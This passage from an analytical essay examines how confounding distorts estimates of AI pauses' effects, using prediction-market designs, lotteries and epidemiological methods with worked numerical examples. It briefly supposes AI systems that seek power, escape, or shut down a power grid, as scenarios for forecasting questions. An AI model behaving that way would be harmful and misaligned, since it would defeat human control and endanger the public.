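In the example of mild and severe alarms, if only the government knows how severe an alarm is, the contracts trade at 34 cents with a pause and 28 cents without one, so pausing looks harmful. If officials trade on what they know, the prices move to 40 cents with a pause and 60 cents without one after a severe alarm, or 10 and 20 cents after a mild one, and both pairs support a pause. However, the evidence might be classified, or belong to a company whose staff may not trade on it. The remedy also works only for prices at the moment of decision, because a price quoted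 a year earlier would still be confounded by alarms that had not yet happened.

### The coin market

Dynomight argues that letting the market make the decision does not remove the bias either. Suppose a blog owner reads appeals from banned commenters only if a market gives them at least a 25% chance of success. The price of one appeal is 30%, and a trader who believes the true chance is 20% considers betting against it. If she is right, the price will probably fall below 25% and the exchange will cancel her bet, but if she is wrong, the bet will stand. Traders like her therefore stay out, and the price remains too high.

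In 2025 Dynomight reduced the problem to a choice between two coins, and Manifold user Bolton Bailey built the market. Hanson reprints the rules from Dynomight's account in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* (2025). Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin that always lands the same way, with a 59% chance that it is heads and a 41% chance that it is tails. Each coin has a contract that pays out on heads. A day before the market closes, everyone learns which kind of coin B is. The coin whose contract has the higher price is then flipped, and bets on the other are refunded.

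Coin A is the better choice given the initial information, but coin B's price soon rose to 90%, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from Manifold's newsletter. The price rose because a buyer of B can hardly lose. If B always lands heads, its price rises, the coin is flipped and the buyer is paid. If it always lands tails, its price collapses and the buyer gets a refund. Another user added derivative markets to correct the price, but they failed to do so.

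Hanson's analysis allows for a small chance, α, that the wrong coin is flipped anyway. A buyer of B then breaks even at:

0.59 × (1 − α) / [0.59 × (1 − α) + 0.41 × α]

If α is zero, this is $1. A price of 90% would fit an α of about 14%.

The test confirms that a conditional price can be far from the probability that matters for the decision, even when everyone knows the true odds. It doesn't show that the market makes bad choices, because everyone knew what B was by the time the market closed, and the prices were right by then. Dynomight therefore described a second version in which the bias lasts until the end. Each day there is a 1 in 30 chance that the market closes immediately and a 1 in 30 chance that the public learns what B is.

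In that version, the market is equally likely to close before or after the revelation. If the market closes first, B is flipped and pays 59 cents on average. If the revelation comes first, B pays $1 when it always lands heads, and its buyers get refunds when it doesn't. B's break-even price is about 74 cents, so the market would flip B even though A was slightly better. The mistake can be much larger than one percentage point. A trick coin with only a 45% chance of always landing heads would still trade above coin A, at about 62 cents.

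Hanson accepts that prices are badly biased in both versions and that taking them at face value would be a mistake. He attributes the bias to information that arrives after traders set a price but before someone decides. If the time of the decision is uncertain, he would hold a new market just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as an option. For AI, this could mean a monthly market on whether to pause that month.

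The newsletter agrees that the coin market failed but calls it an artificial case, comparable to gerrymandering in a democracy. The traders knew the exact odds, the organizers scheduled a revelation before trading closed, and the market's prices determined the choice. The scheduled revelation is the least artificial of these features for AI, since a pause usually results from new evidence of danger. The newsletter also describes a market that chose rock-paper-scissors moves against a single player and won 4–3, but random moves would have won about half the time.

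Some critics of futarchy claim that letting a market make decisions would create its own confounding. In one of their examples, a market decides whether to build a giant, useless bronze bull. If traders believe that only a prosperous country would approve the bull, they take approval as a sign of prosperity and bid up the contract conditional on it, so the market approves the bull. The market could reject a rescue package for a failing economy for the opposite reason. It could also reject a pause, because traders would take its approval as a sign of danger.

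This argument counters Hanson's claim that the bias disappears once market prices determine the decision, but only if traders still learn something new from the final price. If they already share the relevant evidence, they learn little from the approval. Nobody has measured how large the effect would be for a real policy.

### Settling decisions by lot

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that a rule such as "choose the option with the highest price" does not always reward honest forecasts, whatever formula sets the payments. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarizes a 2014 result by Chen and colleagues that a market does reward honest forecasts if every option has some chance of being chosen at random and the rewards are divided by that chance. Dividing by the chance of selection is inverse probability weighting, the method used in the zidovudine study.

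Dynomight's 2022 proposal uses a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, the bettors get their money back and the decision-maker chooses freely. If it lands on 20, the bets stand and a coin toss decides. Because the bets count only when a coin decides, no hidden cause can influence both the choice and the outcome in those cases. The decision-maker can use the market prices to choose in the other 95% of cases.

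*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* argues that conditional markets can be used with causal decision theory, which favors the action with the best effects, if a lottery settles the bets. Evidential decision theory (EDT) instead favors the action that would be the best news. The post recommends making the decision at random only 0.1% of the time.

Whether randomizing a few decisions corrects the prices depends on which bets stand, as calculation 1 shows. If a coin toss settled 5% of decisions but bets stood whether or not the coin decided, the prices would be 19.4 cents with a pause and 11.6 without one, barely better than the original 20.8 and 11.4. If bets stood only when the coin decided, the prices would be the correct 9.6 and 15.5.

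Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise approve, since calling off a change usually does less harm than making a random one. A reader pointed out that the bets would have to be conditional on the rejection being random. With that amendment, the scheme estimates the effect of a pause in the futures where governments choose one. In calculation 1, the risk is 20.8% if such pauses go ahead and 33.4% if a lottery cancels them. But cancelling a pause is the more harmful option, because it means continuing to train dangerous models, usually after an alarm.

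Traders also have little reason to study a question if their bets have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of counting. *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes multiplying the subsidy by 1,000, from $10,000 to $10 million, and paying an insurer about $10,010 to cover the small chance of having to provide it. Readers replied that traders would still face enormous variance and would have to tie up their money in bets that are almost always refunded.

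Critics also fear that the rich could buy decisions. Suppose a lottery settles 1% of cases by coin toss and officials otherwise follow the higher price four times out of five. A contractor who inflates the price of its own bid wins the contract in 79% of cases, while its money is at risk in only 0.5%. It would break even on a stake of about 158 times the contract's value. An AI company that wanted to avoid a pause could do the same. Other traders would profit by betting against it, but only if they could match its stake and were willing to wait.

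The objection concerns manipulation. If enough people trade honestly, the price of bets that count only when a coin toss decides still estimates the causal effect. There is very little practical experience with this. niplav (2024), in *0.836 Bits of Evidence In Favor of Futarchy*, set up markets on randomized trials of self-improvement methods and ran two of the trials, on a work-timing technique and vitamin D. The forecasts had logarithmic scores of −0.326 and −0.333, compared with −0.69 for guessing. Those scores are equivalent to giving about a 72% chance to what happened, but two trials are too few to establish much.

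### Would anyone draw lots over a pause?

Dynomight recommended the die but hoped that NATO would not use it to decide on a no-fly zone. Most people would feel the same about a global AI pause. In calculation 1, a government that would otherwise pause after an alarm raises the risk of catastrophe by 15 percentage points if the coin toss makes it carry on. If a lottery leaves 1 in 1,000 decisions to the coin, this adds 0.0075 points to the risk on average. If the catastrophe killed all 8 billion people, that would mean about 600,000 expected deaths, which is a lot to accept for a better forecast. With the 20-sided die, expected deaths would be 50 times as high.

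Traders would also have to believe that officials would follow the lottery. Suppose that officials ignored the coin whenever they disagreed with it, always pausing after an alarm and never pausing without one. The prices would then be 25 cents with a pause and 5 without, further from the truth than with no lottery. Traders would have good reason to expect officials to do this, since few governments would continue dangerous training because of a coin toss. One government also couldn't commit the others to the result. Commenters on *No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* noted that the method works only for people who agree to take part.

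A lottery may not be needed after a public alarm. If traders know as much about the alarm as the government does, the ordinary prices of 25 and 40 cents are already the useful ones. A lottery helps most when the government has secret evidence, but that is also when the government would be least willing to leave the decision to chance.

An easier option is to wait for a decision that is close to random. Hanson has suggested election markets that count only if the vote is nearly tied. A market on an AI pause could count only if a legislature passed or rejected the pause by one or two votes. Dynomight objects that a narrow election result can have effects of its own, such as riots. A pause that passed by one vote might be widely evaded or soon repealed, so it would be weak evidence about a pause with broad support.

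Companies could randomize much smaller pauses. After a model passed its safety tests, a developer could toss a coin to decide whether to release it immediately or four weeks later, then count the serious security flaws and cases of misuse in the following three months. Anthropic could vary its 14-day wait before using a new model in research. Bets on these outcomes would settle within months, and a company could repeat the experiment many times.

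If serious incidents followed 30% of immediate releases and 20% of delayed ones, a randomized trial would need about 290 releases in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. No company releases models that often. A company could instead give different customers access on different dates, which would provide thousands of cases, but a flaw that one customer discovered could affect the rest.

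Such trials could show whether a few extra weeks let a developer find problems before the public does, and perhaps whether competitors speed up when one company waits. They couldn't measure what happens when every developer stops for years, whether some would train models in secret, or how fast developers would race once the halt ended. Companies would also agree to toss a coin only when they thought both options were reasonably safe, so the trials would leave out the cases after an alarm, when a pause makes the most difference in calculation 1.

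## Where the medical comparison holds for AI pauses and where it fails

Governments are unlikely to decide on a global AI pause at random, so anyone estimating its effects has to reason from cases in which somebody chose to pause. Epidemiologists face the same problem when they lack a randomized trial. They can interpret a difference between treated and untreated patients as an effect of the treatment only if certain conditions hold. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* notes that researchers typically can't test these conditions fully with statistics and have to justify them with knowledge of the subject. Some of the conditions hold partly for AI pauses, and others fail outright.

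### Pauses without an alarm

The zidovudine study needed both treated and untreated men with every kind of history, a condition epidemiologists call positivity. Other comparisons need it too. Without it, according to *Causal inference concepts applied to three observational studies*, researchers can estimate an effect only with modelling assumptions they can't test.

Calculation 1 met the condition because governments paused 5% of the time without an alarm. Suppose instead that they never did. The risk is still 25% if they pause after an alarm, 40% if they carry on after one, and 5% if there is no alarm, but nothing shows what a pause without an alarm would do. These are some of the assumptions an analyst could make:

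| Assumption about a pause without an alarm | Risk after such a pause | Total risk if governments always pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It lowers the risk in the same proportion as a pause after an alarm | 3.1% | 9.7% |
| It does nothing | 5% | 11% |
| It wears out public patience and makes a later pause less likely | 6% | 11.7% |
| It lowers the risk by the same 15 points as a pause after an alarm | −10% | Impossible |

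The last row contradicts itself, but the record of past pauses would fit the other three equally well.

*Toward New Directions in Human Biology* distinguishes cases that are missing by chance from cases that can't exist, such as a hysterectomy for someone born without a uterus. Pauses by a single company without an alarm are rare but possible, since Anthropic delayed its pre-training in November without citing an incident. A joint pause by all the major governments without an alarm may be politically impossible.

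A government that plans to halt training only after an alarm needs the 25% and 40% figures and can ignore the missing one. Campaigners who want a global halt before anything goes badly wrong are recommending a treatment that nobody has tried, so they have to base their case on how AI development works.

### What counts as a pause

Researchers often estimate how many deaths obesity causes by comparing people with different body mass indexes (BMI, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres). In 2008 Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman argued that such estimates don't answer a clear question. People can reach a BMI of 20 through exercise or liposuction, and their risk of death may differ even though their BMI is the same. *Causality and causal inference in epidemiology* reports their conclusion that nobody can attribute 100,000 deaths a year to obesity without specifying an intervention.

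"A pause" is at least as vague. The 25% risk after an alarm in calculation 1 could be an average over very different pauses. With invented numbers:

| Who pauses after an alarm | Share of pauses | Risk of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One company | 10% | 39% |
| One country | 20% | 42% |
| All countries, with no extra safety research | 20% | 26% |
| All countries, using the time for safety research | 50% | 15% |

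The average risk given a pause is 25%. A government that relied on this figure to halt training on its own would raise the risk from 40% to 42%, perhaps because less careful countries would take the lead. Forecasters who agreed on every risk in the table could still disagree about the average if they expected different kinds of pause. One who expected half of all pauses to involve a single country, and only a fifth to be worldwide with safety research, would put it at 33%.

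How a pause comes about may matter too. *Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* points out that choosing a treatment can differ from having it assigned. Mothers who choose to start breastfeeding may continue longer than mothers who start because of a program, so their babies' weights may differ. A company that decided to stop training would probably use the time differently from one that stopped under a court order. The people who order a pause also may not control how long it lasts. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the German government announced a three-month moratorium on nuclear power, which grew into a plan to close all of Germany's nuclear plants.

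In *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, Pearl (2018) disputes Hernán and Taubman's argument. He takes P(death | do(obesity)) to describe the smallest change that would make someone obese while leaving everything else alone, whether or not anyone could make that change. He compares obesity to smoking, which no law can stop. Researchers still want to know how smoking affects cancer, because the effect is a stable biological fact that helps them judge many policies. If smoking had no effect on cancer, they could conclude that a higher cigarette tax would not prevent cancer.

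In the AI version of Pearl's smallest change, all large training runs would stop while everything else stayed the same. An estimate of that effect would be useful, because if the effect were zero, no treaty could reduce the risk merely by stopping training runs. But much of the dispute over pauses is about things this thought experiment holds fixed, such as how rivals react and what happens when the halt ends. Pearl also accepts that a partly specified instruction, such as "paint the wall red or blue", has a range of effects rather than one. "Governments pause AI" is also only partly specified, so on either view a forecaster has to say which pause they mean.

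### Rivals who speed up

Medical comparisons usually assume that treating one patient, for example with digoxin, doesn't affect another patient's outcome. *Implementing TMLE in the presence of a continuous outcome*, a guide to one statistical method, lists this among the necessary assumptions. The assumption is much less plausible for AI companies because they compete, so one company's pause could affect the others.

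Suppose two companies each have a 4% chance of causing a serious accident in a given year. One pauses, and its risk falls to 1%. The other speeds up to take advantage, and its risk rises to 6%. The expected number of accidents falls only from 0.08 to 0.07, but comparing the two companies suggests that pausing cuts the risk by five-sixths. If the second company had sped up enough to reach 8%, the expected number would have risen to 0.09, and the pause would have looked even more effective.

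A pause can also make rivals more careful. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic reviewed its own tests and then paused some of its work. If one company's pause lowers a rival's risk, comparing the two companies understates the pause's benefit.

Comparing companies that pause with companies that don't would not show how a pause affects the risk of the worst outcomes, even if the companies ignored one another. If one company's AI caused human extinction, the staff of a paused company would die too. Both companies would always have the same outcome, so the relative risk between them would be 1 whatever effect the pause had. A worldwide halt would leave no rivals to speed up, but it would also leave no unpaused companies for comparison.

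### Early and late pauses

The hormone therapy studies went wrong partly because they started counting heart attacks after some of the harm had already happened. A similar mistake can make a late AI pause look protective, because a late pause can happen only if the world has survived until then.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10% in each of three five-year periods, and pauses do nothing. Of 2,000 imagined futures, 380 end in catastrophe during the first ten years. Half of the other 1,620 then pause, and the rest carry on. Over the whole 15 years:

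| | Futures | Catastrophes | Risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pause after ten years | 810 | 81 | 10% |
| No pause | 1,190 | 461 | 38.7% |

The useless pause appears to cut the risk by about three-quarters because all 380 early catastrophes are counted among the futures without a pause, although they happened before anyone had decided whether to pause. Epidemiologists call the period that a patient has to survive to get a treatment "immortal time". Comparing only the futures that reached year ten, and counting catastrophes from then on, corrects the error and gives a risk of 10% with or without a pause.

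The Forecasting Research Institute's shutdown question has the same fault. If AI killed everyone before any developer had tried to shut down a power-seeking system, that world would count as one without a shutdown. Counting it that way would make shutdowns look safer, so the fault can't explain why the forecasters associated shutdowns with higher risk.

Researchers also disagree about whether hormones do more good in women who start soon after menopause. There is no comparable evidence about the timing of AI pauses. An early halt would give researchers time before dangerous systems existed, but they would have only weaker models to study, and developers could keep buying chips and train much larger models as soon as it ended. A late halt would give researchers better evidence, but it might come after a dangerous system had already escaped. The lesson about when to start counting applies to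 pauses, but we can't use the medical evidence on when to start treatment to decide when to pause.

### How one pause affects the next alarm

Zidovudine raised men's CD4 counts, and doctors used those counts to decide who got zidovudine next. Public policy can create the same feedback loop. *Estimating the causal impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 spread* describes how the number of infections and the public mood influenced each new round of restrictions, after earlier rounds had influenced both. *Policy Evaluation during a Pandemic* (2021) considers studies of how restrictions affected the economy. Adjusting for the current number of infections fails in these studies if the restrictions change that number, as they are meant to.

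A company that has paused has more time to look for problems and so may report more alarms, a complication that didn't arise with CD4 counts.

Suppose that two companies each have four hidden security flaws. The one that pauses finds three of them, and the other finds one. An analyst who measured danger by the number of flaws found would conclude that pausing triples it. Comparing only companies that had found the same number could make the pause look much better than it is. If unpaused companies find only a quarter of their flaws, one that has found three has about 12 in total, compared with about four at a paused company. Weighting, as in the zidovudine study, would help only if the records also showed how much testing each company had done.

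### COVID-19 restrictions

Restrictions during the COVID-19 pandemic applied at a scale between individual patients and the whole world. There were many regions to compare, each with its own count of infections and deaths. But *The impact of policy restrictions and mobility changes on excess mortality*, a study of the Netherlands, notes that governments were more likely to impose restrictions when infections surged, and a surge by itself leads to more deaths.

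Goodman-Bacon and Marcus (2020), in *Using Difference-in-Differences to Identify Causal Effects of COVID-19 Policies*, discuss a popular way to deal with this. The method takes the change in infections in a place that locked down and subtracts the change over the same period in a place that didn't. Their running example compares Madrid, which locked down on 14 March 2020, with Liverpool, which locked down ten days later. The subtraction removes any fixed difference between the cities, but the result is the effect of the lockdown only if infections in Madrid would have changed as they did in Liverpool had Madrid not locked down.

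Goodman-Bacon and Marcus give several reasons to doubt this. Madrid's outbreak was growing much faster than Liverpool's. Spain had closed schools the day before the lockdown, while Liverpool's schools stayed open. Public transport use fell in both cities days before their lockdowns, so people were responding to the same news as their governments. The cities also affected each other, since 3,000 football fans traveled from Spain to a match in Liverpool on 11 March.

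Even the choice between comparing absolute and proportional increases can reverse the answer. Suppose that infections per 100,000 people rose from 20 to 90 in Madrid and from 2 to 12 in Liverpool. The increase was 70 in Madrid and 10 in Liverpool, so Madrid's lockdown looks harmful. But infections grew 4.5-fold in Madrid and sixfold in Liverpool, so the lockdown looks helpful. Goodman-Bacon and Marcus point out that the assumption of equal trends generally can't hold on both scales. Weill, Stigler and colleagues (2021), in *COVID-19 Mobility Policies Impacts*, found that minor changes to a common version of the method could make the same policy appear to increase or reduce people's movements.

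Goodman-Bacon and Marcus recommend plotting the estimates for each day before and after a policy, since a trend that begins before the policy can't be its effect. They also advise choosing comparison areas with similar outbreaks and stating the direction of any bias that remains. In their example, Britain's social distancing advice probably lowered infections in Liverpool, so comparing Madrid with Liverpool would make Madrid's lockdown look less effective than it was. This bias therefore couldn't explain a finding that the lockdown helped.

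Chernozhukov, Kasahara and Schrimpf (2020), in *Causal Impact of Masks, Policies, Behavior on Early Covid-19 Pandemic*, tried to separate the effect of US state policies from the effect of alarming news. In their model, recent infections and deaths influence both what governments order and what people do voluntarily, which in turn influence later infections. They therefore adjusted for the recent level and growth of infections and deaths, and used Google's mobility data to measure behavior.

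Policies explained more than half of the fall in people's movements, and the rest was voluntary. The researchers estimated that without stay-at-home orders, there would have been 37% more infections by the start of June 2020 (interval 6% to 63%). They couldn't tell whether closing schools had a large effect or none, because almost all the states had closed them at about the same time, which is a failure of positivity. They also warned that only a controlled experiment could truly validate such a model, and that none was possible.

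Voluntary caution also complicates the AI comparison. *Stay-at-home orders associate with subsequent decreases in COVID-19 cases and fatalities* gives a hypothetical example in which the declaration of a national emergency on 13 March led some counties to issue orders and millions of people everywhere to stay at home. Even if the orders did nothing, infections would fall after them, and a before-and-after study would attribute the decline to the orders. *On the Use of Two-Way Fixed Effects Models for Policy Evaluation* (2021) notes that the first wave ended by June 2020 even in states that never had a mandatory lockdown. An AI alarm could similarly make companies more careful without anyone ordering a pause. The calculations above treated alarm only as a sign of higher risk, so they may overstate how much worse alarm makes pausing look.

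Haber, Clarke-Deelder and colleagues (2021), in *Problems with Evidence Assessment in COVID-19 Health Policy Impact Evaluation (PEACHPIE)*, reviewed 36 published studies of COVID-19 policies and judged only four to have a suitable design. Of the 27 studies they examined in full, three dealt adequately with other changes at the same time. Many articles also used "lockdowns" without defining which policies they meant, which is the kind of vaguely defined treatment that worried Hernán and Taubman. Some researchers accepted that they couldn't separate the policies. For example, *Lockdown effects in US states* (2020) describes its estimate as the average effect of a "combo" that includes a lockdown.

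A restriction imposed for a reason other than rising infections is a better test. In November 2020 Denmark locked down seven of its 98 municipalities because a mutated virus had spread there from farmed mink, and officials feared it would make the coming vaccines less effective. The number of infections played no part in their choice. *Short, stringent lockdowns halted SARS-CoV-2 transmissions in Danish municipalities* (Ege, 2024) compared six of the seven with weighted averages of other municipalities whose infections had followed a similar path. By the end of the year, the six had 31% fewer infections on average than their counterparts.

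Even this case is open to dispute. An earlier study compared the same municipalities with their neighbors and found no significant effect. In three of the six, infections levelled off shortly before the lockdown began. Ege attributes this to the prime minister's announcement a few days earlier, which also urged people there to get tested. Tests rose from about 2,500 to 9,500 a day, which could have reduced infections by itself.

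The AI counterpart would be a halt for reasons unrelated to danger, such as a court order over copyright that forced one developer to stop training for a year. Researchers could then compare that developer's security flaws and incidents with those of its rivals. They would still have to account for rivals speeding up, and the result would apply to a halt by one company, not a global one.

### Counts and judgments

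The conditions so far concern comparisons between past cases, whereas a risk estimate conditional on a pause is a judgment about a future that will happen only once. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* explains that researchers can't generally observe a causal effect in a single case, because the case either gets the treatment or doesn't. Medical researchers get around this by averaging over many patients, but they couldn't do the same for a pause because there is only one world.

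The analogy with medicine is weaker for some forecasts. Confounding arises in a drug study because doctors choose which patients get the drug, but a forecaster who imagines a pause added to today's world is already estimating P(Y | do(X)), and correcting that estimate for confounding would introduce an error. Under the inputs of calculation 1, such a forecaster would put the risk at 9.6% with a pause and 15.5% without. A reader who assumed that alarm had confounded these figures, and subtracted that calculation's 15.3-point correction, would conclude that pausing lowers the risk by 21 points, which is impossible when the risk without a pause is only 15.5%.

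But a judgment can also be confounded, and scoring can encourage this. Suppose a contest scores forecasts of some lesser disaster, and counts them only if governments pause. The Brier score, a common measure, is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the disaster happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. If the disaster follows 20.8% of pauses, a forecaster who says 20.8% will average 0.165, and one who gives the interventional figure of 9.6% will average 0.178. The contest therefore rewards the confounded answer, much as conditional markets do.

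Forecasters, like doctors, learn from cases. A doctor guessing the death rate on digoxin from memory would recall patients who were very ill when they started it, and would probably guess too high. Someone whose idea of an AI pause comes from the events of 2026 may likewise imagine a pause in which companies have been hacked, even if the question doesn't mention hacking.

Surveys can also mix the two kinds of estimate. Suppose ten forecasters all accept the inputs of calculation 1 and so agree that pausing would lower the risk by 5.9 points, but five report the conditional probabilities and five report the interventional ones.

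| | Risk with a pause | Risk without a pause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five forecasters who consider what a pause would be a sign of | 20.8% | 11.4% |
| Five who imagine adding a pause to today's world | 9.6% | 15.5% |
| Average of all ten | 15.2% | 13.5% |

The published average would suggest that pausing is slightly harmful, which none of the forecasters believes. Recruiting more forecasters wouldn't help if the new ones split in the same way.

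On balance, the difference between medical counts and forecasters' judgments affects the remedy for confounding more than the risk of it. Without knowing how the forecasters interpreted the question, nobody can assume that a pause-conditional figure is confounded in the way that a crude drug study is, or that it isn't. Medical researchers can't learn from a database why a doctor prescribed digoxin in 1995, but a survey organizer can ask forecasters what they imagined had led to the pause and request separate estimates with and without an alarm. People don't always know what influenced their own estimates, but their answers would still be better than a correction based on a guess about what they had in mind.

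### Questions to ask about a pause-conditional figure

Medical journals already ask for similar details. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement* (Langan, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) gives a checklist for drug studies that use existing health records. Researchers should explain how they defined the treatment, when they counted a patient as treated, and why they chose their comparison group, and should discuss confounding by indication as a possible explanation of the result. *Policy Trial Emulation*, a set of slides on evaluating stay-at-home orders, similarly starts with definitions of the policy, the places under study and the comparison.

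Four questions serve much the same purpose for AI pauses. The last column gives the answers for the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 survey, whose estimates imply an extinction risk of about 24% with a shutdown and 10% without one.

| Question | What the answer should include | The experts' shutdown figures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Which pause? | Who stops what, for how long, and whether safety research continues | Developers try to disable or destroy one of their own AI systems, successfully or not |
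| Why did it happen? | The event, rule or political change that led to it | The system had sought power |
| What was known then? | How serious the alarm was, and what the forecaster was to assume about it | Only that the AI had sought power, which could mean anything from hacking to seizing a weapon |
| Compared with what? | The same situation without the pause, counted from the same date | Every world without a shutdown, including those in which no AI ever sought power |

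A survey that wanted to know the effect of a pause could instead ask:

*Suppose that in March 2027 an AI system shuts down a national power grid for three days, and that its developer confirms the cause. In April the United States and China order all their companies to stop training models larger than today's largest for one year, while safety research continues. How likely is it that AI will cause human extinction by 2100? How likely is it if the same incident happens and neither government orders a halt?*
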